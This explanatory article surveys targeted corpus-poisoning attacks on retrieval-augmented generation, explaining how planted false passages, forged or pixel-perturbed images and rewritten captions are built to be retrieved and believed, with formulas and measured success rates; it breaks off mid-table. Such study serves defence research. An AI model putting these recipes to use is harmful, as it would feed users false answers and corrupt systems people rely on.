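# Planting false text and images in retrieval corpora: how often targeted attacks succeed and what limits them

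## What is attacked, and how is success counted?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents or images for material relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all work in roughly this way. Developers add the search because a language model on its own has no information about events after its training, has gaps in specialised fields such as medicine, and sometimes invents facts.

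The search also lets outsiders influence the answer, because many of these collections draw on sources that strangers can write to, such as Wikipedia and the open web. If an outsider's item gets into the collection, the search may pass it to the model. Corpus poisoning means planting false items to make the system give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) described in *PoisonedRAG* what they call the first such attack on RAG, and many later studies build on their account of the system and the attacker.

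### From question to answer

The collection, called the corpus, can be very large. The three corpora that Zou and colleagues used each hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million short texts from Wikipedia and web pages. No language model could read that many texts for every question, so a separate model, the retriever, picks out a few.

It does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that represents a text, and the retriever's training places texts with related meanings close together. The system computes an embedding for every item in the corpus ahead of time. When a question arrives, it computes one for the question too and measures how close the two lie, often by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

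cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists) and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow. With embeddings of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 with the same question. Some systems, including the default one in Zou and colleagues' experiments, use the dot product alone, so the score depends on length as well as direction. For example, a passage at (8, 6) has the same cosine with the question as the one at (4, 3) but twice the dot product.

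The retriever sorts the corpus by this score and returns the best k items, where k is often five. To be returned, a planted item must outscore the genuine item that would otherwise rank kth, so the score it needs depends on what else the corpus holds.

Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reorders the shortlist. The retriever encodes the question and the passage separately, which is fast but coarse. A cross-encoder, the type of reranker tested in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), encodes the two together and can pick up finer signs of relevance, but it is too slow for millions of texts. Other systems use a language model as the reranker. In the product-search pipeline that Yin, Wang and colleagues built for *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a language model reorders the retriever's top ten documents and passes on the best five.

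What remains goes to the generator, the model that writes the answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole process in two lines:

R(q, D) = the k items of D whose embeddings are most similar to that of q

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where q is the question, D the corpus, F the generator, P a standing instruction on how to answer, and y the answer. In this basic form nothing tells the generator which items come from a reliable source. It also brings its own knowledge from training, which may agree with the retrieved items or contradict them.

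### Searching a collection of images

A text question and a photograph are not directly comparable, and there are two usual ways round this. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, tested both. In the first, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) writes a caption c for every image I, and the retriever compares the question with the caption:

score(q, I) = sim(E_text(q), E_text(c))

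The other way uses a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, whose joint training puts a picture and a fitting description near each other in a single embedding space. CLIP is the best-known example. The question then meets the image directly:

score(q, I) = sim(E_text(q), E_image(I))

An attacker's task depends on whether the system searches images by caption or in an embedding space shared with text. With captions, a picture's rank depends on what the captioning model wrote about it, so a detail missing from the caption has no effect on the search. That detail can still affect the answer, because the generator in Liang and colleagues' systems receives the picture and never the caption. With a shared space, the picture's rank depends directly on its pixels.

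Corpora of image-caption pairs complicate this a little. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that compares a text question with the images only, although the generator also uses the captions. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the question is itself an image-text pair, such as a photograph of a building with the words "which building is this?", and the retriever matches it against 481,782 image-text pairs.

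### The targeted attack

The attacker picks a target question and an incorrect target answer. In Zou and colleagues' running example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook. In Liu and colleagues' example, the attacker wants the system to identify a photograph of the White House as Buckingham Palace. The attacker then adds a few poisoned entries to the corpus. All the honest entries remain, including those that contain the right answer, and the attacker does not change the retriever, the generator or the user's question.

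In symbols, the corpus D becomes D ∪ Γ, where Γ is the set of poisoned entries. For M target questions Q₁ to Q_M with target answers R₁ to R_M, the attacker looks for the Γ that maximises

(1/M) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ F(Qᵢ, R(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ), P) = Rᵢ ]

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the questions on which the attack worked. The quantity is the attack success rate. Γ is tiny compared with D. Five entries for one question make up about two in every million texts in the smallest of Zou and colleagues' corpora.

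Corpus poisoning in the narrow sense plants a false statement meant to serve as evidence for the model's answer. Three related attacks differ in aim or method. Untargeted disruption spoils the answers to many questions at once without determining what each wrong answer will be. Prompt injection plants an instruction for the model to follow. Training-data poisoning changes a model's parameters before anyone uses it, whereas a poisoned corpus leaves the parameters unchanged and has an effect only when the search returns the planted item.

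These categories sometimes overlap. The attacks Yin and colleagues examined are mostly prompt injection, and the attacker rewrites a product page already in the corpus instead of adding a new one. Their work is still relevant to false evidence because an injected instruction has to get past the same retriever and reranker.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Studies describe the attacker's access to each component separately. White-box access to a model means that the attacker has its parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any word or pixel would shift the model's output. Such access is plausible for retrievers because many are free to download. Zou and colleagues note that NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a program that answers questions about a user's own files, uses a public retriever by default.

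Black-box access means that the parameters are hidden, but papers use the term for different situations. In Tran and colleagues' survey, a black-box attacker can query the retriever and see the ranked results, while Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot even query it. Liu and colleagues call their strictest setting "no-box", which is probably the clearer name. In an intermediate setting, which Tran and colleagues class as grey-box access, the attacker builds an entry against a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, and hopes the entry will transfer, meaning that it will also work against the hidden model.

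| Study | Access to the retriever | Access to the generator | Poisoned entries per target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | none, or white-box | none | 5 texts |
| Liu and colleagues | none, or white-box | none | 5 image-text pairs |
| Ha and colleagues, targeted attack | none, or white-box | none | 1 image-caption pair |
| Liang and colleagues | none | none | 1 image |

Studies differ on whether the attacker can also read the corpus. Zou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot, while Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume in *ShieldRAG* that the attacker can. Wei, Hu and colleagues are testing defences, so they have reason to assume a strong opponent.

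Nearly all of this work, however strict the setting, assumes that the attacker knows how the user will word the question (in Liu and colleagues' case, also which picture comes with it) and can get an entry into the corpus. The wording matters because the retriever uses it to compute its score, and real users phrase the same question in many ways. Inserting an entry is plausible for some corpora. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and they mention fake news sites and company insiders as other routes. But experimenters add the entry themselves, so their published success rates leave out the chance that an editor, a crawler or a filter would have kept it out. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false notes planted in the stored memory of AI agents, is an exception because its end-to-end rate accounts for how often the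 false note was written.

### Three rates

An attack can fail because the search never returns the poisoned entry, or because the generator receives the entry but still answers correctly. Separate rates for retrieval and generation show how often each failure happens.

Retrieval success is the share of target questions for which a poisoned entry is among the items passed to the generator. Papers measure it differently. Liang and colleagues pass on only one image, so the poisoned image must rank first. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a looser count, in which any planted document in the top k is a hit, even one written for a different question. Zou and colleagues report precision (the share of the k retrieved texts that are poisoned) and recall (the share of the planted texts that are retrieved). When five texts are planted and five are retrieved, precision and recall are equal, and a value of 0.8 means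 that on average four of the five texts given to the generator are false, whereas a hit requires only one. Yin and colleagues separately count how often poisoned entries reach the reranker and how often they reach the generator.

The second rate is answer success given retrieval, which is the share of questions that received the target answer among those where the poisoned entry reached the generator. It can be measured by running the whole system and looking only at those questions. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) counts success this way, with retrieval as a precondition. For this part of their measurements, Liang and colleagues instead skip the search and give the entry to the generator for every question. The results of the two methods can differ. If the generator is hardest to mislead on the same questions where retrieval fails, skipping the search gives a lower rate than running the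 whole system.

End-to-end attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all target questions for which the complete system gives the target answer, but papers count it differently. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the response. Wei and colleagues require the response to support the target answer and not the correct one. Liang and colleagues also require the search to have returned the poisoned image. *ToxicRAG* excludes questions on which the system adopted the false claim before any poisoning.

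### Putting the rates together

The three rates are connected by an identity from elementary probability:

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(target answer | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(target answer | not retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker picks 100 questions and plants one entry for each. The search returns the entry for 80 of them, and on 60 of those 80 the generator gives the target answer, a rate of 75%. On the other 20 questions the generator never meets the planted entry, but on one of them it makes the very mistake the attacker wanted, a rate of 5%. Then

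ASR = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61

The success rate given retrieval in this experiment is 75%. The end-to-end rate is 61%, or 60% under Liang and colleagues' rule, which excludes the lucky mistake. If four of the 60 questions had also received the target answer before the attack, *ToxicRAG*'s rule would give 56%. The highest figure is a third larger than the lowest, although each is correct under its own rule.

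Under this formula, retrieval also limits the ASR. Even if the generator followed the false entry every time it was retrieved, the ASR would rise only to 0.80 + 0.01, or 81%, unless retrieval improved. Tests that give the poisoned entry directly to the generator miss this limit because they set P(retrieved) to 1. Yin and colleagues criticize earlier work on product recommendations for this. If the system has a reranker, P(retrieved) is the chance that the entry makes the shortlist times the chance that it then stays on it.

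The last term is not zero, though dropping it often makes little difference. Ha and colleagues ran a control in which each false caption came with a blank image. The search returned none of these entries, yet the target answer still appeared on 4.8% of the questions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, looked for the target answer in responses from a clean corpus and found it in 17 of 100, or in 8 of 100 with a larger generator. They used a plain text match, which also counts responses that mention the target answer without endorsing it, so the generator presumably gives the target answer by mistake less often than these figures suggest.

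Liang and colleagues' rule excludes the second term, so their figures can be used to check the first. With a corpus of 30,000 images and a shared embedding space, the weakest of three retrievers returned the poisoned image for 66.75% of questions and the strongest for 84.05%. When given the poisoned image directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the target answer 69.5% of the time. Multiplying each retrieval rate by 69.5% gives 46.4% and 58.4%, close to the lowest and highest end-to-end rates they measured for that model, 46.35% and 58.97%. For this attack, whether the model follows the image therefore seems nearly independent of whether the search finds it.

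## What makes a planted passage get retrieved and believed?

Researchers learned to get planted passages retrieved before they learned to control the resulting answers. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built short passages that a retriever returned for a wide range of questions, including ones the attacker had not seen. They did not use a language model to write answers, and counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 search results.

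Their attacker had white-box access to the retriever and looked for the passage a with the highest average similarity to n sample questions:

(1/n) · Σᵢ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a)

E_q and E_p are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages. The procedure started from an ordinary passage and replaced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using gradients to estimate which replacement would most raise the passage's average dot product with the questions. Because the dot product is linear, this average equals the dot product of the passage embedding with the mean of all the question embeddings. A single passage should therefore work best on questions close to that mean. To cover a more varied set, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar questions into clusters and built a passage for each cluster.

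Success depended heavily on the retriever. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen questions when the retriever was Contriever, whose basic version learns from unlabelled text. When the retriever was DPR, which learns from matched questions and passages, a single passage never reached the top 20, and planting 50 passages raised the rate to 18.8%.

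These passages read as gibberish, so they could spoil search results but could hardly serve as evidence. Zhong and colleagues also tested passages that began with a fixed conspiracy slogan, optimising only the rest of the text. Contriever returned the slogan for 11.7% of questions with one planted passage and 59.6% with ten, although it answered none of the questions.

### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues added control over the answer with PoisonedRAG, an attack they posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Each planted text is designed to produce one target answer to one target question.

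The attacker wants the set of planted texts that maximises the attack success rate, but finding it directly is hard. The attacker has no access to the generator. Even with its parameters, optimising a text by gradients through a large language model takes a lot of compute, and the result may not work on other models. Zou and colleagues instead derived two conditions that each planted text P should meet for a question Q and target answer R.

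Under the retrieval condition, P must be among the k texts that the search returns. For a single planted text this means

sim(Q, P) > s_k

where s_k is the score of the kth-best genuine text. If the attacker wants planted texts to fill all k places, every one of them must beat s₁, the score of the best genuine text in the corpus.

The generation condition requires the generator to give the target answer when P is the only text in its context:

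F(Q, {P}) = R

The reasoning, which is a rule of thumb, is that a text that misleads the model by itself is also more likely to mislead it alongside other texts. Zou and colleagues call both the retrieval and generation conditions necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, since a text that never reaches the generator cannot affect the answer. It is less clear that the generation condition is necessary, because a passage might mislead the model only in combination with something else in the context. Dahal and Xiong later tested that possibility.

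Making a planted passage easier to retrieve can make it less likely to be believed, and vice versa. A copy of the question would match it closely but contain no answer. A detailed argument for the false answer may lead the generator to repeat it, but one embedding represents the whole passage, so each sentence of argument can move that embedding away from the question's.

Zou and colleagues resolved this by building the text from two parts:

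P = S ⊕ I

Here ⊕ means joining end to end. Part I supports the false answer, and part S brings the whole text close to the question without weakening I. The researchers had GPT-4 write I, then tested the generation condition by giving I to a language model as the only context. If the model did not give the target answer, they generated another version. This took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

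An attacker without access to the retriever cannot measure how close S ⊕ I is to the question. Zou and colleagues therefore used the question itself as S. Almost any retriever will place a question near a text that repeats it, and the repetition adds no claim that conflicts with I. With white-box access, the attacker can optimise S instead. The order of S and I made little difference on Natural Questions, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with S first and 96% with I first.

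### Results on the first models

The experiments used 100 closed questions (those with a short factual answer) from each of three datasets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles; and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages from Bing. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked it by hand. They planted five texts per question in each corpus, and Contriever passed the top five results to the generator. Before the attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO.

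The attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO when the attacker had no access to the retriever and the generator was Google's PaLM 2. Across all eight generators and three datasets, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. These figures are historical, because newer models have replaced PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. But the planted texts are still in use. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, tests a defence against them.

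Repeating the question in the planted text was a reliable way to get it retrieved. On Natural Questions, the success rate stayed between 95% and 97% with three different retrievers, and it fell only to 95% with a much larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia texts. By contrast, passages that Zhong and colleagues had optimised for one retriever worked on fewer than 0.5% of questions with a closely related one. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the planted texts did not target, those texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them, and the answers did not change.

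The attack was weaker against an agent, a system that works in steps and writes its own search queries. It succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. This may be partly because the agent's queries no longer repeat the user's wording.

Zou and colleagues found that the remaining attacks failed either because a genuine text reached the generator along with the planted ones or because the planted text itself contained the right answer. For example, for a question about the name of a chemical ion, GPT-4 had written the false passage as a story about an imaginary universe where the acetate ion is called "sulfate". GPT-3.5 read the passage and answered "acetate".

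Later measurements on newer generators vary. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, ran the same attack on 500 questions from Natural Questions and three small open models, and it succeeded about 73% of the time on each. Dahal and Xiong used the passages that Zou and colleagues had released and found the target answer in 92 of 100 responses on the same dataset. Both teams used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so most of the gap of nearly 20 points must come from something other than the generator. The questions and planted texts differed, and Yang and colleagues looked for the target answer only in the first sentence of the response.

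### Entries that meet only one condition

If both conditions matter, a text that meets only one should succeed less often. Zou and colleagues tested several such texts, again planting five per question and using PaLM 2. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the share of the five passages in the context that were planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
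|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 3% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| Passages optimised by the method of Zhong and colleagues | 1% / 99% | 1% / 100% | 3% / 97% |
| Supporting text only (I) | 69% / 48% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 36% |
| Characters optimised to mislead a generator | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Both parts (S ⊕ I) | 97% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 91% / 89% |

The generation condition matters because a retrieved passage has almost no effect if its text doesn't support the false answer. When copies of the question filled the entire context, the target answer appeared for at most 6% of questions, a rate that accidental matches could explain.

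Testing the supporting text alone doesn't separate the conditions as cleanly, because that text often meets the retrieval condition too. For example, a passage about who wrote a song will contain the song's title, and so will the question. On HotpotQA, these texts filled nearly every place among the retrieved passages without S, and they succeeded on one more question than the complete attack. The conditions hardly conflicted there, perhaps because HotpotQA questions tend to name specific people and works that few genuine passages discuss together.

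On the other two datasets, adding the retrieval part, S, to the supporting text raised success by 28 points on Natural Questions and 34 points on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions it also doubled the planted text's share of the context. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on that dataset with newer generators. False text written without regard to retrieval filled 29% of the places in the context and succeeded on 35% to 37% of questions, while the two-part text filled 91% and succeeded on about 73%.

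The experiment with optimised characters is weaker evidence than it appears. Zou and colleagues adapted a method for defeating the safety training of language models to find strings that made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, give the target answer. The search returned none of these strings, and Zou and colleagues attribute their failure to the retrieval condition. But PaLM 2 wrote the answers in this experiment, and the result does not show that the strings would have misled PaLM 2 if they had been retrieved.

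They also planted an instruction to give the target answer and included the question to help retrieval. This succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items, 93% of HotpotQA items and 71% of MS-MARCO items. The instruction did worse than false evidence on every dataset, though on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO it also reached the generator less often.

### Five entries for five places

Five planted texts can fill all five places in the context, leaving the generator little or no genuine evidence. They filled all five on HotpotQA and an average of 4.8 on Natural Questions. The headline success rates of 97% and 99% therefore mostly measure how a model answers when it receives only false texts that agree with one another.

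Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts were planted:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false text alongside four genuine ones misled the model about half the time, and two alongside three genuine ones did so on 64% to 76% of questions. The model's answers evidently did not just follow the majority of the texts. A likely reason is that a genuine text can rank highly for being on topic without containing the answer, whereas every planted text states an answer directly.

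Dahal and Xiong saw a similar difference when they changed the number of texts planted per question. Planting five texts instead of one raised the number of responses with the target answer from 60 to 96 out of 100 on HotpotQA, and from 64 to 92 on Natural Questions. For the HotpotQA runs with one planted text, they also recorded how much genuine evidence remained in the context. The attack succeeded less often when more of it remained, but still worked in 10 of the 21 cases where all the supporting passages were present (48%). It succeeded in 31 of 57 cases where some were present (54%) and in 19 of 22 where none were (86%).

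Five planted texts might work better than one because they corroborate each other, or because they push genuine passages out of the context. Dahal and Xiong's removal tests help separate these explanations. For each successful attack, they deleted the planted passages from the context, kept the remaining passages in order, and ran the generator again. On Natural Questions with five planted texts, poisoning had changed the answer to the target for 90 of the 100 questions, and 87 of those lost the target answer after the deletion.

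They then gave the generator each planted passage by itself. At least one passage alone reproduced the target answer in 96 of 96 successful cases on HotpotQA and 91 of 92 on Natural Questions. With a larger generator, Llama 3.1 70B, the same was true in 95 of 95 HotpotQA cases. So combining passages was rarely necessary to produce the target answer, and the extra four seem to have helped mainly by displacing genuine evidence.

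These figures do not mean that one planted passage will succeed 96% of the time in a working system, because the tests covered only attacks that had already succeeded, used five passages that could each reproduce the effect, and included no genuine text to compete with them. Planting one passage and running the whole system gave the 60 and 64 out of 100 reported above. High scores were also to be expected because Zou and colleagues had screened the supporting texts with essentially the same test, the generation condition, when they made them. The new finding is that passages screened this way in 2024 still mislead Llama 3 models. Other attacks, including *One Shot Dominance* (2025) and *DenialRAG* (2026), plant a single text by design, so their wording matters more because they cannot crowd out the genuine evidence.

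### Passages that need genuine evidence to work

A planted passage could in principle mislead a system without containing the false answer. Suppose a user asks in which country a film's director was born. The planted passage names the wrong director and mentions no country, but a genuine article in the corpus gives that person's birthplace as Portugal. A model that combines the two will answer "Portugal".

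Dahal and Xiong call this split knowledge and built a probe for it from 311 HotpotQA candidates. Let A be the genuine passages the false answer depends on, B the planted passage, and H everything else the search returned. They ran the generator on four versions of the context:

A + B + H, A + H, B + H, H

A case counts as strict if the target answer appears with A + B + H but with none of the other three. The answer depends on both the genuine and the planted passages only in these cases.

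The probe rarely worked. With Contriever and the small Llama 3 model, the target answer appeared in 27 of the 311 cases, and 7 of those were strict. Retrieval explains part of the shortfall, because the search has to return both A and B and did so in only 149 cases. But even when both passages reached the generator, fewer than 5% of cases (7 of 149) were strict successes.

In 17 of the 27 cases, the planted passage alone produced the target answer, although it was designed not to. The generator may have supplied the missing half, the genuine fact, from its training rather than from A.

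The seven strict cases show that the generation condition is not strictly necessary, since in each the planted passage misled the model only in combination with a genuine one. But seven is too few to suggest a practical attack, at least with passages built this way. With BGE as the retriever, two strict cases remained. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model, there were none, although five ordinary planted passages per question still led it to give the target answer on 95 of 100 HotpotQA questions.

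## How are false images and captions built so that the search returns them?

An attacker can get a text passage retrieved by copying the question into it, because almost any text retriever will then rank it highly. This doesn't work when the search compares the question with images, because the retriever ranks them without using their captions.

This is why the search returned none of the false captions that Ha and colleagues attached to blank images. In a second control, they attached the false captions to the genuine images for the questions. The search returned these entries 43.2% of the time, presumably because a copied picture has the same embedding as the original and ties with it. But the generator gave the target answer on only 4.8% of questions, the same rate as with blank images. Retrieving a false caption alongside a picture that contradicted it therefore made no measurable difference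 to the answers.

In this system, the picture therefore determines whether the search returns the entry, and it can also support or weaken the caption once the generator processes both. Text poisoning has the same retrieval and generation conditions, but here one picture has to help meet both.

Liu and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, an older method designed for text, on two datasets of questions about what a photograph shows. It produced the target answer on 0% of questions from InfoSeek and 2% from OVEN. Each planted entry paired the false text with a picture made by an image generator. The test therefore shows that good text fails when its picture looks too little like the user's, but not whether text would fail without a picture.

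### Forging a picture for a text question

The localized poisoning attack, which Ha and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2026, plants one image-caption pair for each text question. In one example, the question asks the colour of a dress, and the attacker picks a wrong answer, such as red. A language model writes a caption that describes the dress as red, and an image generator then creates a picture to match the caption.

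The attacker needs no access to the retriever for this. A question about the colour of a dress names the dress but not the colour, so its embedding should lie near pictures of that dress in any colour. A forged picture of the dress in red can therefore score nearly as high as the real one. The forged picture also agrees with the caption, so the generator receives two pieces of evidence for red, whereas in the control the picture and caption conflicted.

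With white-box access to the retriever, the attacker can also adjust the forged picture's pixels. Each step moves the picture a little closer to the question in the embedding space:

I_{t+1} = Π_ε [ I_t + η · ∇ cos(E_image(I_t), E_text(q)) ]

I_t is the picture after t steps, and I₀ is the image generator's original. E_image and E_text are the retriever's two encoders, q is the question, and cos is the cosine similarity between their outputs. The gradient ∇ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the cosine would rise if that value rose. The step size η sets how far the picture moves each time. If a step takes the picture further than a distance ε from I₀, Π_ε moves it back to the nearest allowed point. The caption isn't in the equation and doesn't change.

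A small ε can be enough because a picture contains so many numbers. If gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i and δᵢ is the change to it, the rise in the cosine is approximately

Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

If no value may change by more than ε, this sum can reach ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|. CLIP models commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to notice individually can add up. The forged picture also only has to score higher than the genuine pictures. In ordinary CLIP models, even a picture and a fitting description often have a cosine of only about 0.3, so a score far below 1 can be enough.

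### Questions that come with a photograph

Liu and colleagues' attack, Poisoned-MRAG (later called MRAG-Corrupter), covers the case where a user submits a photograph with the question, so the retriever can compare images with images and text with text. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a defence study that re-ran several of these attacks, describes a retriever that adds an entry's image embedding to its text embedding and scales the sum to length 1. It does the same for the query.

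Multiplying out the two sums shows where the score comes from. Let p and u be the embeddings of the user's photograph and words, and I and T those of an entry's image and text. Apart from the scaling, the score is

(p + u) · (I + T) = p·I + u·T + p·T + u·I

The first term compares the two images, the second compares the two texts, and the last two compare an image with a text. The table applies this to the White House example, with invented numbers. The scaling doesn't affect the ranking as long as image and text fit each other about equally well in every entry.

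| Entry in the corpus | p·I | u·T | p·T + u·I | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: another photograph of the White House, accurate text | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| False text, generated picture of Buckingham Palace | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| False text, the user's own photograph | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| False text, generated picture with adjusted pixels | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.10 |

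The second row shows the PoisonedRAG recipe. Its text repeats the question and scores well above the genuine text, but its image scores below the genuine image by an even larger margin. The third and fourth rows show the two versions of Poisoned-MRAG.

In the "dirty-label" version, the attacker pairs a copy of the user's own photograph with text that supports the target answer. The two images are identical, so p·I takes its highest possible value, and the attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the retriever. The name comes from work on poisoned training data, where a dirty label is one that doesn't fit its image. A person who looked at the entry would see the White House above a text about Buckingham Palace.

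The "clean-label" version avoids that mismatch. The attacker generates a picture that fits the false text, here one of Buckingham Palace, and then looks for a small change δ that brings the entry closer to the query. In *DSPrompt*'s notation, the attacker chooses δ to maximise

sim( Φ(q), Φ(I₀ + δ, T) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Φ is the retriever's combined embedding, q is the user's photograph and question together, and I₀ is the generated picture. δ is the change made to the picture's pixels, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The resulting picture and caption appear to match and may even be harmless by themselves, since a picture of Buckingham Palace labelled as such is accurate. They mislead when the search returns them for a photograph of the White House. The attacker needs gradients to find δ, and so needs the retriever or a close substitute.

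Without its pixel changes, the clean-label attack is just a generated picture with false text that fits it, which is very close to the PoisonedRAG baseline. That baseline never produced the target answer on InfoSeek, while Liu and colleagues report success rates of up to 98% on it for their own attack. Both use much the same false text, so most of the difference must come from the picture's similarity to the user's photograph.

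In *DSPrompt*'s re-run without a defence, the pixel changes made a clean-label entry rank first for every InfoSeek question, but the attack succeeded on only 60% of them, below the rates in the original study. Every failure therefore happened after retrieval, when the generator gave some other answer.

Both versions assume that the attacker has the user's image. The dirty-label version plants a copy of it, and the clean-label version uses it to compute Φ(q) and work out which way to push the pixels. The assumption is reasonable if users submit well-known pictures from the web. But if someone photographs a building and asks about it a moment later, nobody else has that file. A different photograph of the same building might be close enough, but then p·I falls below its maximum and the entry has to compete with genuine photographs of the building that have the same advantage.

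### One entry for a whole class of pictures

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) loosens that assumption. Its basic attack plants a single image-text pair for one target query. As in PoisonedRAG, the planted entry is built to meet one condition for retrieval and another for generation. The image gets the pair retrieved, and the text carries the attacker's response. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the text in attacks of this family as either false knowledge or instructions to the model, so the method overlaps with prompt injection.

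A second version of the attack targets a class of queries, such as all photographs of one kind of place. The attacker alters the planted image so that its embedding moves toward the centre of the class, and therefore does not need the particular photograph a user will submit.

Zhong and colleagues did the same for text when they aimed one passage at the mean embedding of a cluster of questions. If all embeddings have length 1, a single entry's average similarity to the queries can't exceed the length of the queries' mean embedding. That length is 1 if the queries are identical and shrinks as they differ more, so a single entry should work best on a class whose pictures look alike.

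Liu, Lai and colleagues re-ran the class version without a defence on two large image collections, Places365 (photographs of different types of scene) and ImageNet (mostly images of objects and animals).

| Class version of PoisonedEye, no defence | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entry ranked first | 82.30% | 71.40% |
| Poisoned entry in the top three | 88.05% | 88.84% |
| Attack success rate | 81.15% | 62.67% |

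The entry reached the top three about equally often on both datasets, but the attack succeeded far less often on ImageNet. Success tracked how often the entry ranked first much more closely. The generator may have relied mainly on the highest-ranked item, so an entry ranked second or third behind a genuine one had little effect. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two datasets, which also differ in other ways.

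*FAIRP* shows more clearly that planted entries succeed less often when they are shared across queries, although its attack has a different aim. Ju and colleagues plant only images and count any wrong answer as a success, as long as the system had answered correctly before. On average, images built for one query succeeded 77.6% of the time, and images shared across a category of queries succeeded 51.6% of the time.

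### Changing only the caption

Captions by themselves are harmless only when the search ignores them, so Ha and colleagues' controls don't show that they are harmless in general. Searches of many picture collections rank entries partly by metadata, meaning the caption, the tags and the alternative text that web pages supply for readers who can't see the image. In a news archive or a shop's catalogue, an outsider may be able to edit a photograph's description even if they can't replace the photograph.

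Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, built an attack called MM-MEPA for such systems. They assume that the retriever scores each entry by a weighted average of two similarities:

score = α · (e_q · e_img) + (1 − α) · (e_q · e_meta)

Here e_q, e_img and e_meta are the embeddings of the question, the image and the metadata, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the search compares the question with the image alone, as in Ha and colleagues' system. For any smaller α, a better-matching caption raises the score. In a hypothetical case where α is 0.5 and the image similarity stays at 0.3, raising the caption similarity from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the score from 0.40 to 0.55.

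The attacker wants a caption close to the question. But a caption that has drifted away from its picture might fail a consistency check, so Edemacu and Shokri set a minimum similarity τ between the two:

maximise e_q · f(t) subject to e_img · f(t) ≥ τ

where t is the caption and f the text encoder. Since t has to be readable language, they don't optimise it by gradients. A language model writes a set of candidate captions, each containing the false claim. A program discards those that fall below τ and keeps the remaining one closest to the question.

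Edemacu and Shokri describe an attacker who knows neither the retriever nor the generator. The attacker still needs an encoder to choose between the candidates, so in practice they would have to use a public one and hope that it ranks the candidates much as the target retriever does.

They added one false caption per question to corpora built from two datasets, MultimodalQA and WebQA, and left the images as they were. A false entry and the genuine entry for the same image then have identical image terms, which cancel when one compares their scores:

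score(false) − score(genuine) = (1 − α) · (e_q · e_false − e_q · e_genuine)

So the false entry outranks the genuine one whenever its caption is even slightly closer to the question. The next table gives the results with BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, as the generator. The system passed one entry to the generator for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA.

| Dataset and retriever | Genuine entry found, before the attack | False caption found | Attack success rate |
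|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
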